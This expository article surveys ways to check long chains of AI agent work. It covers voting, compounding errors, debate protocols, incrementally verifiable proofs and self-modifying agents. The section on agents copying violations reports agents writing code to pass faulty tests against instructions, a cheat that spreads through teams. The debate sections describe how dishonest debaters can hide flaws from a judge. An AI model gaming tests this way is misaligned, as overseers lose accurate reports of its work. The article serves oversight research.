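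Voting lowers accuracy on any step where the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time and its errors agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right result to about 23 percent. The experiment avoided such steps partly because the prompt supplied the strategy, so it tested whether agents can follow clear instructions for a million steps, not whether they can work out what to do. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents the result as support for a theory in which redundant checks keep errors near zero in deep chains. The theory assumes that local checks are sound, and it does not extend to debates between agents, whose messages can be persuasive but wrong.

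The number of steps each vote covers also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally when each answer took many steps. This is probably partly because whole sequences of steps rarely match. For the same reason, the expected cost of voting in Meyerson and colleagues' formula grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

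Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant along a chain. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

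To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many of these were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the history contained more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they also got worse after a faulty one.

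The two effects weaken different parts of the argument. A proof that no error ever occurs depends only on the error rate after a correct history, which the length effect raises. The effect of earlier mistakes matters when the system relies on correction, because the agent is least reliable when it has something to repair. It also matters when a harmless mistake can lead to a harmful one. For example, an agent that miscounts its spending may still be within its budget, but if each miscount makes the next more likely, it may soon overspend.

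Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier answers from the context helped the other models, and MAKER does something similar by giving each call only the current position. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, while DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could not do more than six. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

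Newer models can complete much longer tasks. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

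A verifier needs much higher reliability than 50 percent. If fatal mistakes came at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability would have a horizon of about 23 minutes at 99 percent. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because they would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent, which are very similar to each other.

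Assuming a constant rate gives only a rough guide. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons are also uncertain. In a forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent.

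### Agents that copy each other's violations

Errors can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent wrote code to return the expected wrong answer.

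Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

These rates undermine both voting and chains. If three independent voters each cheat 7 percent of the time, a majority cheats in 1.4 percent of votes. If all three have seen an accepted cheat and cheat 94 percent of the time, a majority cheats in 99 percent. In a chain, each agent might see only the accepted work of the one before, and cheat 4 percent of the time after honest work and 94 percent after a cheat. The formula for correction, with e = 0.04 and r = 0.06, then gives a long-run share of 40 percent cheaters. A verifier who had measured the rate only after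 honest work would have predicted 4 percent.

Cheats still influenced later agents after they were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted.

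Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Within a single conversation, however, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39 percent of cases.

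The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports a similar result from an informal test. Mawer planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, but no run removed it either, so it would still have been there for the next agent. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so we don't yet know how often such a chain reaction starts in ordinary work.

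A verifier can allow for this influence by including the shared record in the state and measuring the error rate separately for records with and without a cheat. Voters should not see each other's answers before they vote. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep many cheats from getting the label that makes them spread. But even if agents see only honest work, a cheating rate of 4 percent per agent would make a first cheat more likely than not within 17 agents.

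## Checking a long chain without rereading all of it

The owner of an agent may be unable to use even a full record of its run. Reading a million steps takes too long, recomputing them takes about as much computation as the run did, and a small random sample will probably miss a single bad step. Debate is meant to solve this by having two AI systems with opposed interests lead a judge to the step they disagree about. Cryptographers have instead designed short proofs that accompany the result.

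### How debate finds one false step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for answers too complex for a human to check. In its recursive form, a defender splits a claim into subclaims, and a challenger picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed subclaim until the judge can directly check the one that remains. The judge follows only one path through the tree of subclaims.

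Suppose the agent with 100 dollars has taken 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps, and the defender claims that the run was correct and ended with 92 dollars spent. The defender gives the agent's state at the halfway point. This splits the claim into two parts, that the first half of the run leads to this state and that the second half leads from it to the end. The challenger picks one half, and they repeat the process on it. After 20 rounds, a single step is left, such as "with 61 dollars spent, a payment of 3 dollars brought the total to 64".

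An honest challenger who knows the truth always beats a false claim. The proof is by induction on the number of rounds left:

- **Base case.** With no rounds left, the claim is about a single step, and the judge can see that it is false.
- **Step case.** Suppose the challenger beats every false claim with d rounds left, and take a false claim with d + 1. If all its subclaims were true, the claim would be true too, so at least one is false. The challenger picks a false one and wins by the induction hypothesis.

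Similarly, an honest defender of a true claim can offer true subclaims every time, and then wins whatever the challenger picks.

The step case assumes that the challenger can find the false subclaim. In the original theory it can, because the debaters have unlimited computing power, as the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents a protocol for debaters with limited computing power, but it requires them to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check.

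### Flaws that nobody can locate

Let x be the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. The defender claims that x is prime, splits the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no divisor of x. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. If the challenger picks a range at random each round, and the defender splits that range into ten again, the chance that the chosen range still contains a divisor after six rounds is one in a million.

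This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments. Ordinary evidence can also cause it. Suppose a report depends on 1,000 independent facts, each 99.9 percent likely to be true. Like the chain of 1,000 handovers, the report probably contains an error somewhere, so a challenger is right to doubt it. But the challenger has to pick one fact to dispute, and the defender wins that dispute 99.9 percent of the time.

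Small inaccuracies can defeat debate even if everyone knows where they are. Suppose the agent buys computing time in fractions of a cent, and the judge accepts any step whose recorded cost is within a hundredth of a cent of the real one. Over 1,048,576 steps, the total could be wrong by 104.86 dollars, more than the whole budget, and the challenger could not win on any step. The step case is valid for "exactly right" but not for "right to within a hundredth of a cent", because if each half of a run is within some tolerance, the whole is only guaranteed to be within twice that tolerance. Over this many steps, the tolerance doubles 20 times.

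### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator only has to say how likely each one is. The prover must then show where these estimates are wrong.

The protocol needs a recursive decomposition. This is a rule that computes the answer to a claim from the answers to its q subclaims, each of which splits in the same way, down to questions that a human can answer after d levels. For the record of a run, q is 2 and the rule is "and". A debate goes as follows:

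1. The prover gives an answer to the original question, and the estimator gives a probability. The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for all combinations of answers. It can therefore express "exactly one of these ten is false, and each is equally likely to be the one".
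4. The system draws a set of answers from these probabilities and applies the rule. The prover gains if the result differs from the latest probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the next round starts with the estimator's probability for it. In the last round, a human's answer takes the place of the random draw.

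In the example with the primes, the estimator can give "x is prime" a probability of 0 and each range a 10 percent chance of containing the divisor. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check. If the prover picks a range at random and predicts that it contains no divisor, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average gain of zero.

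An estimator could also hide a large error by spreading it across many facts. Suppose an argument needs 1,000 facts, all of them true. A dishonest estimator assumes that exactly one is false, and so gives each fact a probability of 99.9 percent and the conclusion a probability of 0. These estimates are also consistent, and an honest prover cannot find any fact on which the estimator is wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points.

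The protocol therefore requires stability. A rule is ρ-stable for a claim if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related. If a conclusion needs all of its q subclaims, ρ is q, because an error in any one of them is enough to make the conclusion wrong. Suppose instead that 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that more than half do. At least two of the eight must be wrong to overturn it. If exactly two of the eight are wrong, chosen at random each time, each is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4.

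With a stable argument, an honest prover can catch a dishonest estimator. The stakes are 1/ρᵈ in the first round and grow by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 in the last. Suppose the estimator's opening probability is wrong by e. It can hide this in the next round only by giving false estimates for the subclaims, and by stability at least one of them must be wrong by e/ρ or more. The prover picks the subclaim with the largest error. The error may have shrunk by a factor of ρ, but the stakes have grown by the same factor, so the estimator still stands to lose as much as before. By induction on the rounds, this amount falls only by what the estimator has already lost, and it loses the rest when the human answers. The estimator therefore loses at least e/ρᵈ in total, which is more than the e/ρᵈ⁺¹ it could gain by misjudging the original question.

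Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subclaim and uses stable arguments. They also prove that for every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average payoff to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin η. Against that estimator, a prover that is right 60 percent of the time can earn little more than 60 percent of an honest prover's payoff. Training that rewards the prover should therefore push it toward right answers.

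The value of this depends on ρ and d, because training needs roughly ρᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal. Three levels of arguments like the one about the drug have 12³ = 1,728 questions at the bottom but need only about 4³ = 64 debates. For the record of 2²⁰ steps, ρ is 2 and d is 20, so training needs about as many debates as there are steps. Splitting the run into halves doesn't reduce the work here because every step is essential.

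Even under these assumptions, the theorem is weaker than checking each answer. It concerns averages, so one debate does not show who is right. The debate also rejects a correct argument if the prover can't find a stable version of it. This may happen with mathematical proofs, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs instead. The theorem proves only that a good estimator exists. Its construction uses the true answers at every stage, so nobody can run it, and training has to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims, and this factor is about 69 billion for 12 subclaims. Arguments with many overlapping pieces of evidence tend to be stable, but they also make this bound largest.

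The paper's definition of stability has changed. An earlier version used conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

### One prover and a random sample

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of which must be truthful. Most of Vaid's agents cheated once they had seen an accepted cheat, which is a reason to doubt that one of two similar systems will stay honest.

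Cryptographers have long known how a single untrusted prover can convince a much weaker verifier that a computation is correct. These methods need a complete mathematical description of the computation. But an agent also consults oracles, which are outside sources such as a database or a human judge. The verifier cannot recompute their answers. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no such method works for every computation with an oracle. A prover can perform every step correctly but lie about one oracle answer, and a verifier that checks only a few answers will probably miss the lie.

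Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, in which the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A false result then requires a sizeable fraction of wrong answers, and a random sample will probably find one. (If one answer affects later questions, the definition counts only the answers someone falsified and not the changes that follow from them.)

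Suppose an agent has to find out whether most of 10,000 customer reviews are favorable, and human judgment of each review is the oracle. In fact 4,500 are favorable. To report a majority, the agent has to falsify at least 501 judgments, just over 5 percent. The check has four steps:

1. The agent lists all its questions and the answers, and sends the verifier a short code computed from the list. Finding a second list with the same code is practically impossible, so the agent can no longer change its answers.
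2. The agent proves, with a short cryptographic proof, that it knows a list that matches the code and leads to the reported result.
3. The verifier picks some positions at random, and the agent reveals the questions and answers there.
4. The verifier puts those questions to a human and compares the answers.

If more than 5 percent of the answers are false, 90 random checks miss all of the false ones less than 1 percent of the time, since 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.0099. The same 90 checks would be enough for ten million reviews. The positions to check must be chosen after the agent has committed to its answers, because an agent that knew the positions beforehand would falsify only the other answers.

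Many computations are not robust. If 4,999 reviews were favorable, two false answers would create a majority. Safety properties are a particularly bad fit for this method because one false answer can hide a violation. Suppose a human has to judge each of 10,000 messages to verify that none reveals a secret. If one answer is false, 90 checks would find it 0.9 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority, which helps against careless judges. But if five people judge each message, a prover can still change the result by falsifying three of the 50,000 answers.

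The second solution extends the database to a polynomial of low degree, which is possible for any database. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a single false entry changes almost every value, and the verifier needs only one query at a random point. Someone the verifier trusts must supply the values of the extended database. This is plausible for a list of prices, but it is hard to see how human judgment could be extended this way.

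### A proof that every step updates

In these protocols, the prover keeps a list and proves something about it only at the end. An agent that runs for months would do better to keep its proof up to date. In *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency* (2008), Valiant imagined a computation that takes many generations of people. Each generation passes the current state to the next and wants to add a proof that this state is correct. Passing on all the earlier states would work, but the record would grow with every step, and every generation would have to read it.

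Incrementally verifiable computation (IVC) replaces that record with one short proof:

1. After t steps, the agent holds the current state and a proof that it is correct.
2. The agent takes one more step, which gives a new state.
3. The agent makes a new proof of the statement "I know a previous state and a valid proof for it, and one allowed step leads from that state to this one".
4. The agent discards the old state and the old proof.

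Checking a proof takes about the same time however many steps it covers. Each new proof therefore has to certify only one new step and a short check of the previous proof, so its length hardly grows. This is an induction carried out during the run, in which the starting state, known to the verifier, is the base case and each new proof adds one inductive step.

Proof-carrying data extends the idea from chains to branching computations. Each message carries a proof that every step leading to it followed a given local rule. In a delegation tree, the rule could require each agent to report a total that equals its own costs plus the totals its subagents report, and that doesn't exceed its budget. Each agent would check its subagents' proofs, and its own proof would show that they had passed. The owner would then verify one short proof for the whole tree.

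The words "I know" in step 3 are essential. For short proofs of this kind, many valid-looking proofs of false statements exist, although nobody can find one in practice. The statement "there is a valid proof for the previous state" would therefore be true even if that state were false. Valiant instead requires proofs of knowledge. Every program that produces an accepted proof must have an extractor, a procedure that can use the program to recover the data the proof is about.

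### Why the security proof stops after a few levels

Suppose a cheating program produces an accepted proof of a false state after d steps. The extractor recovers the previous state and its accepted proof. Because the last step was allowed and the final state is false, the previous state must be false too. The extractor is therefore also a cheating program, one that produces an accepted proof of a false state after d − 1 steps. Repeating the argument d times leads to a false starting state, which is impossible because the verifier knows the starting state.

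This induction is incomplete because it ignores the size of the programs. The cryptographic assumptions apply only to programs of limited size, and each extractor may be much larger than the program it works on. Chiesa, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors*, explain that if each level raises the size to the power c, a program of size n becomes an extractor of size about n to the power cᵈ after d levels. If each level squares the size, this is n to the power 2ᵈ.

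For a program of size 1,000, the extractor's size after one, two, three and four levels is 10⁶, 10¹², 10²⁴ and 10⁴⁸. Suppose that breaking the cryptography takes 2¹²⁸ operations, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The argument still gives a contradiction after three levels, but after four the extractor is so large that it could have broken the cryptography anyway, so its existence no longer contradicts the assumption that the cryptography is secure.

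"The extractor has polynomial size" holds at the start, and each level preserves it. By induction it holds at every fixed depth, but with an exponent that depends on the depth. Security for long computations requires one exponent that works even when the depth grows with n. How deep the argument can go depends on how much each level adds:

| Effect of each level on the size | Size after d levels | Size for n = 1,000 and d = 10 | Depth at which the size is still polynomial in n |
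|---|---|---|---|
| Adds n | (d + 1) × n | 11,000 | Any polynomial in n |
| Doubles it | 2ᵈ × n | 1,024,000 | Proportional to log n |
| Squares it | n to the power 2ᵈ | 10³⁰⁷² | Constant |

Any property that leaves a quantity unstated, such as "polynomial", "short", "accurate enough" or "very likely", can likewise survive each single step but fail over an unbounded number of them, as with the tolerance of a hundredth of a cent in the debate about spending. The remedy is to state the quantity in the induction hypothesis. For example, one tries to prove "the size is at most f(d, n) after d levels" rather than "the size is polynomial after d levels". The step case then shows how fast f has to grow.

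### How to reach greater depths

*When Can We Incrementally Prove Computations of Arbitrary Depth?* (Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi, 2025) says it is unclear whether the argument fails at greater depths because existing schemes are insecure there or because the known proof techniques are too weak. Chiesa and colleagues report that developers usually assume the whole chain is as secure as a single proof.

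One solution is to make the chain of proofs shallower than the chain of steps. In Valiant's construction, the prover merges two proofs whenever they cover the same number of steps. After 13 steps it holds three proofs, which cover 8, 4 and 1 steps. At step 14, the new proof merges with the one-step proof, leaving proofs for 8, 4 and 2 steps. A million steps need only about 20 levels of merging, but even 20 are far too many if the extractor's running time squares at each level. Valiant therefore assumed a more efficient extractor, whose running time is a multiple of the prover's rather than a power of it.

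*Recursive Composition and Bootstrapping for SNARKs and Proof-Carrying Data* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2012) uses wider trees. If each proof combines 1,000 others, three levels cover a billion steps. The paper shows how to turn any chain of polynomial length into a computation of constant depth, where the ordinary security argument works. For computations that branch, the result applies only when the depth is already constant.

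Campanelli and colleagues studied how depth and security are related in general, and proved three results:

- Suppose an IVC scheme has only a weak form of security at some large depth, which holds for infinitely many settings of the security level but perhaps not for all. It then has ordinary security at some smaller depth.
- Security does not decline gently. If a scheme loses its ordinary security at every depth beyond a constant, one cannot save even a weak but noticeable level of security at any such depth.
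- From a scheme that is secure at depth d, one can build another that is secure at depth dᵏ, where k may itself grow, as long as dᵏ stays polynomial. This can raise a constant depth to a polynomial one with only logarithmic extra cost.

The third result gives a new scheme and does not show that the original one is secure at the greater depth.

Some schemes avoid the growth of the extractor. In those that Chiesa and colleagues study, every party, including a cheater, has to consult an idealized random function. The extractor can then read the hidden data from the cheater's queries, without running the cheater again. They prove that in this setting recursion does not reduce security, for computations of any size or depth. Deployed systems use ordinary hash functions instead, so the result is only a guide for them. Maller, Mohnblatt and Zapico (2025) propose another idealized model, in which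 IVC is secure at polynomial depth.

For deterministic computations, in which the starting state and the inputs fix every later state, a security proof can compare the prover's claims with the one correct run. In 2022, Paneth and Pass, and independently Devadas and colleagues, used this to build IVC from learning with errors (LWE), the standard assumption that nobody can efficiently solve large systems of linear equations whose results contain small random errors. *Model-Generic Incrementally Verifiable Computation from Updatable BARGs*, by Aldema Tshuva and Oshman, extended this to inputs that arrive during the run and to computations spread over many machines. It shows how to construct proofs for many steps in such a setting, given a short proof for one. *Incrementally Verifiable Computation for NP from Standard Assumptions*, by Datta, Jain and colleagues (2025), covers nondeterministic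 computations, in which a state may have several allowed successors, but needs a much stronger assumption.

| Work | Computations covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bitansky and colleagues | Chains of polynomial length | Short proofs with an extractor; secure hash functions |
| Chiesa and colleagues | Any size and depth, with branching | An idealized random function and an extractor that does not rerun the prover |
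| Aldema Tshuva and Oshman | Deterministic, including streaming and distributed ones | LWE or one of two other standard assumptions |
| Datta and colleagues | Nondeterministic chains | Secure program obfuscation, plus LWE or a similar assumption |

A language model that picks its words at random can still be part of a deterministic computation if the random numbers count as inputs. Answers from outside sources are harder to handle, because a prover could invent them.

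### Growing proofs for agents that consult oracles

*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) combines IVC with oracles in two ways. The first is for robust computations. The verifier again checks a small random sample of the oracle's answers, but now the prover sends a single proof and nobody challenges it afterward. The setup therefore hides the choice of sample, and the verifier keeps a secret key that reveals it. The prover can update its proof without this key.

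Their security argument assigns each claimed state a potential, the smallest number of wrong oracle answers with which the computation could have reached it. If 450 of the first 1,000 reviews are favorable and the agent claims 510, the potential is 60. The potential starts at 0, a correct step cannot raise it, and a wrong answer raises it by at most 1. If a robust computation with Q oracle calls ends in a false result, its final potential is at least εQ, so by induction on the steps, at least εQ answers were wrong. The argument does not extract a whole run, so nothing grows from level to level.

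That would be enough if the proof contained one consistent run. But a cheater's proof may yield pieces that do not fit together, and Goldwasser and Kalai show that the same count holds on average for such pieces. Each hidden check then multiplies a cheater's chance of success by about 1 − ε.

For a proof in the middle of a run, the claimed state itself has to be robust. One wrong answer is enough to turn a count of 450 favorable reviews into 451, so the guarantee does not cover a claim of 451, even if the final majority is robust. Whoever sets up the system must also set an upper limit on the length of the run. The proof's length grows only with the logarithm of this limit, so the limit can be enormous, but the chain is not strictly unbounded. The proof also grows with the amount of memory the computation uses, which could be large for an AI agent.

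Only someone with the secret key can check such a proof, and Goldwasser and Kalai prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a public verifier always checks the same oracle answers for a given proof. The computation reports the majority of 10,000 answers, all of which are 1, and the verifier reads 90 of them. If the other 9,910 answers are changed to 0, the verifier still reads the same 90 answers and accepts the same proof, but the majority is now 0. The full proof is harder because it has to fix the oracle before the setup takes place. The result rules out every public verifier that uses no randomness, has public parameters much shorter than the input, and checks only a vanishing share of the oracle's answers, however long the proof is. It leaves open whether a public verifier that makes random choices could do better.

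Their second approach is to have the oracle, such as a database or service, digitally sign each pair of question and answer. The agent then proves that every answer it used had a valid signature. Anyone can check the proof without holding a secret key or consulting the oracle. The computation doesn't have to be robust, because changing even one answer would require a forged signature. This suits safety claims much better than sampling does. If a trusted service signs its verdict on each of the 10,000 messages, the agent cannot hide a message that reveals a secret.

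| | Robust computation | Signed oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check the proof | Holders of the secret key | Anyone |
| Oracle questions the verifier asks | A number proportional to 1/ε | None |
| Effect of one wrong answer | Must not change the claimed result | May change the result |
| What the oracle must do | Answer the sampled questions | Sign every answer |

Both approaches rest on LWE, in most cases in a stronger form that rules out even some attacks that take more than polynomial time.

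### What the proof certifies

Such a proof certifies that a given program, with given inputs and oracle answers, reached a given state. It can support the argument about gates, which depends on the gate having actually run. If the certified program includes the gate, someone who was not present can confirm that every payment in the computation passed the gate's check. The proof does not cover payments made outside that computation.

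*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses recursive proofs to show that an agent runs the program its owner registered. This can expose an attacker who has replaced the program, but it does not show that the program has good goals. If the registered program contains a model that deceives its owner, the proof is still valid, because the model did run as recorded.

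A signature also shows only who gave an answer. The seller who added a fee to the price of the market report could sign the listed price, and the agent could prove that it had calculated correctly from that price. The owner would still go over budget, but would have signed evidence for a complaint.

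## Agents that must trust the proofs of their successors

So far, every verifier has stood outside the chain. An agent that rewrites its own program or builds a successor to continue its work must do some of the verifying itself. Before handing over, it has to establish that the successor will act safely, even though it can't know what the successor will see or decide. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their agents act only on formal proofs, so the question becomes what one formal theory can prove about another.

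### Where the step case needs reflection

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, build such an agent from two parts. A suggester, which nobody has to trust, proposes an action together with a formal proof that the action is at least as good as a default, such as doing nothing. A checker tests the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it takes the default. If everything the agent's theory proves is true, the agent can expect to do at least as well as the default.

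Suppose the agent with 100 dollars works this way, and an action counts as safe if it keeps total spending within 100 dollars. The agent reasons in a theory T. It wants to start a successor that follows the same rule but reasons in a theory T′. To approve the successor, it has to prove line 4 of this argument:

1. The successor's program allows an action only if the action is the safe default or comes with a proof in T′ that it is safe.
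2. So any other action the successor takes is one that T′ proves to be safe.
3. Whatever T′ proves to be safe is safe.
4. So whatever the successor does is safe.

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's program, and line 2 follows. Line 3 is part of the reflection principle for T′, the statement that whatever T′ proves is true. Without line 3, the agent knows only that a proof will exist. It can't check that proof, because the successor hasn't found it yet.

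The full argument also needs two facts about the environment: that the action installs the new program, and that the new default is at least as good as the old one. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that a similar proof works for environments described by certain cause-and-effect diagrams.

Line 3 is no problem if T′ is much weaker than T. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, proves that every theorem of PA is true, so an agent that reasons in ZFC can approve a successor that reasons in PA. But an agent would normally want a successor that can prove at least as much as it can. The simplest choice is to keep the same theory (T′ = T), but then line 3 fails.

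### Löb's theorem and the obstacle it creates

In 1955, Martin Löb answered a question that Leon Henkin had asked about statements that assert their own provability. For any theory T that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list, Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

Suppose that a theory T proves "if T proves A, then A". Then T also proves A. The proof of this result uses a self-referential statement L, defined as "if T proves L, then A". A theory can therefore prove that its own proof of A would be reliable only if it can prove A anyway.

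1. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then A", because that is what L says. T also proves that it proves L, since it can check the proof. Combining the two, T proves A.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves A".
3. With the assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then A". But this statement is L.
4. So T proves L, and by line 1 it proves A.

A theory T that proves only truths can't prove the false statement A, "paying 500 dollars keeps total spending within 100 dollars". By Löb's theorem, T therefore can't prove "if T proves that this payment keeps spending within 100 dollars, then it does". If A is instead 0 = 1, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that T is consistent.

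By Löb's theorem, a theory that includes reflection for itself as an axiom proves everything. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, an agent using it could prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default. An agent using ZFC, by contrast, can't approve even an exact copy of itself, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. This also affects agents that never change, because in this model keeping the same program counts as rewriting it into an identical one.

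Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on as before. It has a further difficulty because it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, it proves everything, so a machine that carried on might happen to find a "proof" in favor of the best possible action. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

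### When every instance is provable but the general claim is not

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) describes an agent that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. Both reason in the same theory S. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a statement that would permit the agent to act. The agent knows that S proves A, but it can't conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it knows that the check will succeed. The agent's owner can solve this by letting the agent act on "S proves A" as well as on A.

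That change is not enough for claims about every step of a chain. Let A(n) be "total spending after n steps is at most 100 dollars". The agent may have proved the single statement "for every n, S proves A(n)" and still be unable to prove "for every n, A(n)". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory could prove the second statement whenever it proves the first.

Weaver gives a short argument that no consistent theory can do so if it contains PA and a program can list its axioms. Now let A(n) be "n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". Working inside S, we can reason about any n as follows:

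- If n is not the code number of such a proof, a finite calculation shows this, so S proves A(n).
- If n is the code number of such a proof, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).

S therefore proves "for every n, S proves A(n)". If S had no gap, it would also prove "for every n, A(n)", which means that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S would then be inconsistent.

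Adding induction axioms doesn't close the gap, because the argument applies to every consistent theory of this kind, including those with transfinite induction far beyond ε₀. A stronger theory can prove that PA is consistent, but it has the same gap for statements about its own proofs.

The owner could extend the agent's permissions again and let it act on "for every n, S proves A(n)". But the agent might then prove "either A is true or S proves A" without being able to prove either part. Letting the agent ignore the words "S proves" altogether would be worse. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the references to proof, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

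### The procrastination paradox

It may seem that a better theory should simply allow agents to trust their own proofs. The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows how this can go wrong. An agent wants a certain button to be pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program. It reasons:

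1. If I wait now, then at the next step I will either press the button or wait again.
2. I will wait again only if I have proved that the button will still get pressed.
3. Whatever I prove is true.
4. So the button will get pressed either way, and I can wait now.

The agent waits, and at the next step it reasons in the same way. The button is never pressed.

Fallenstein and Soares formalize this by giving pressing a value of 1 and waiting the value of whatever the agent does next. The agent presses by default and waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. An agent whose theory includes reflection for itself can prove this, so it waits. An agent using ZFC can't prove line 3, so it finds no such proof and presses the button. In this case the Löbian obstacle keeps the agent from accepting a bad argument, and any way around the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

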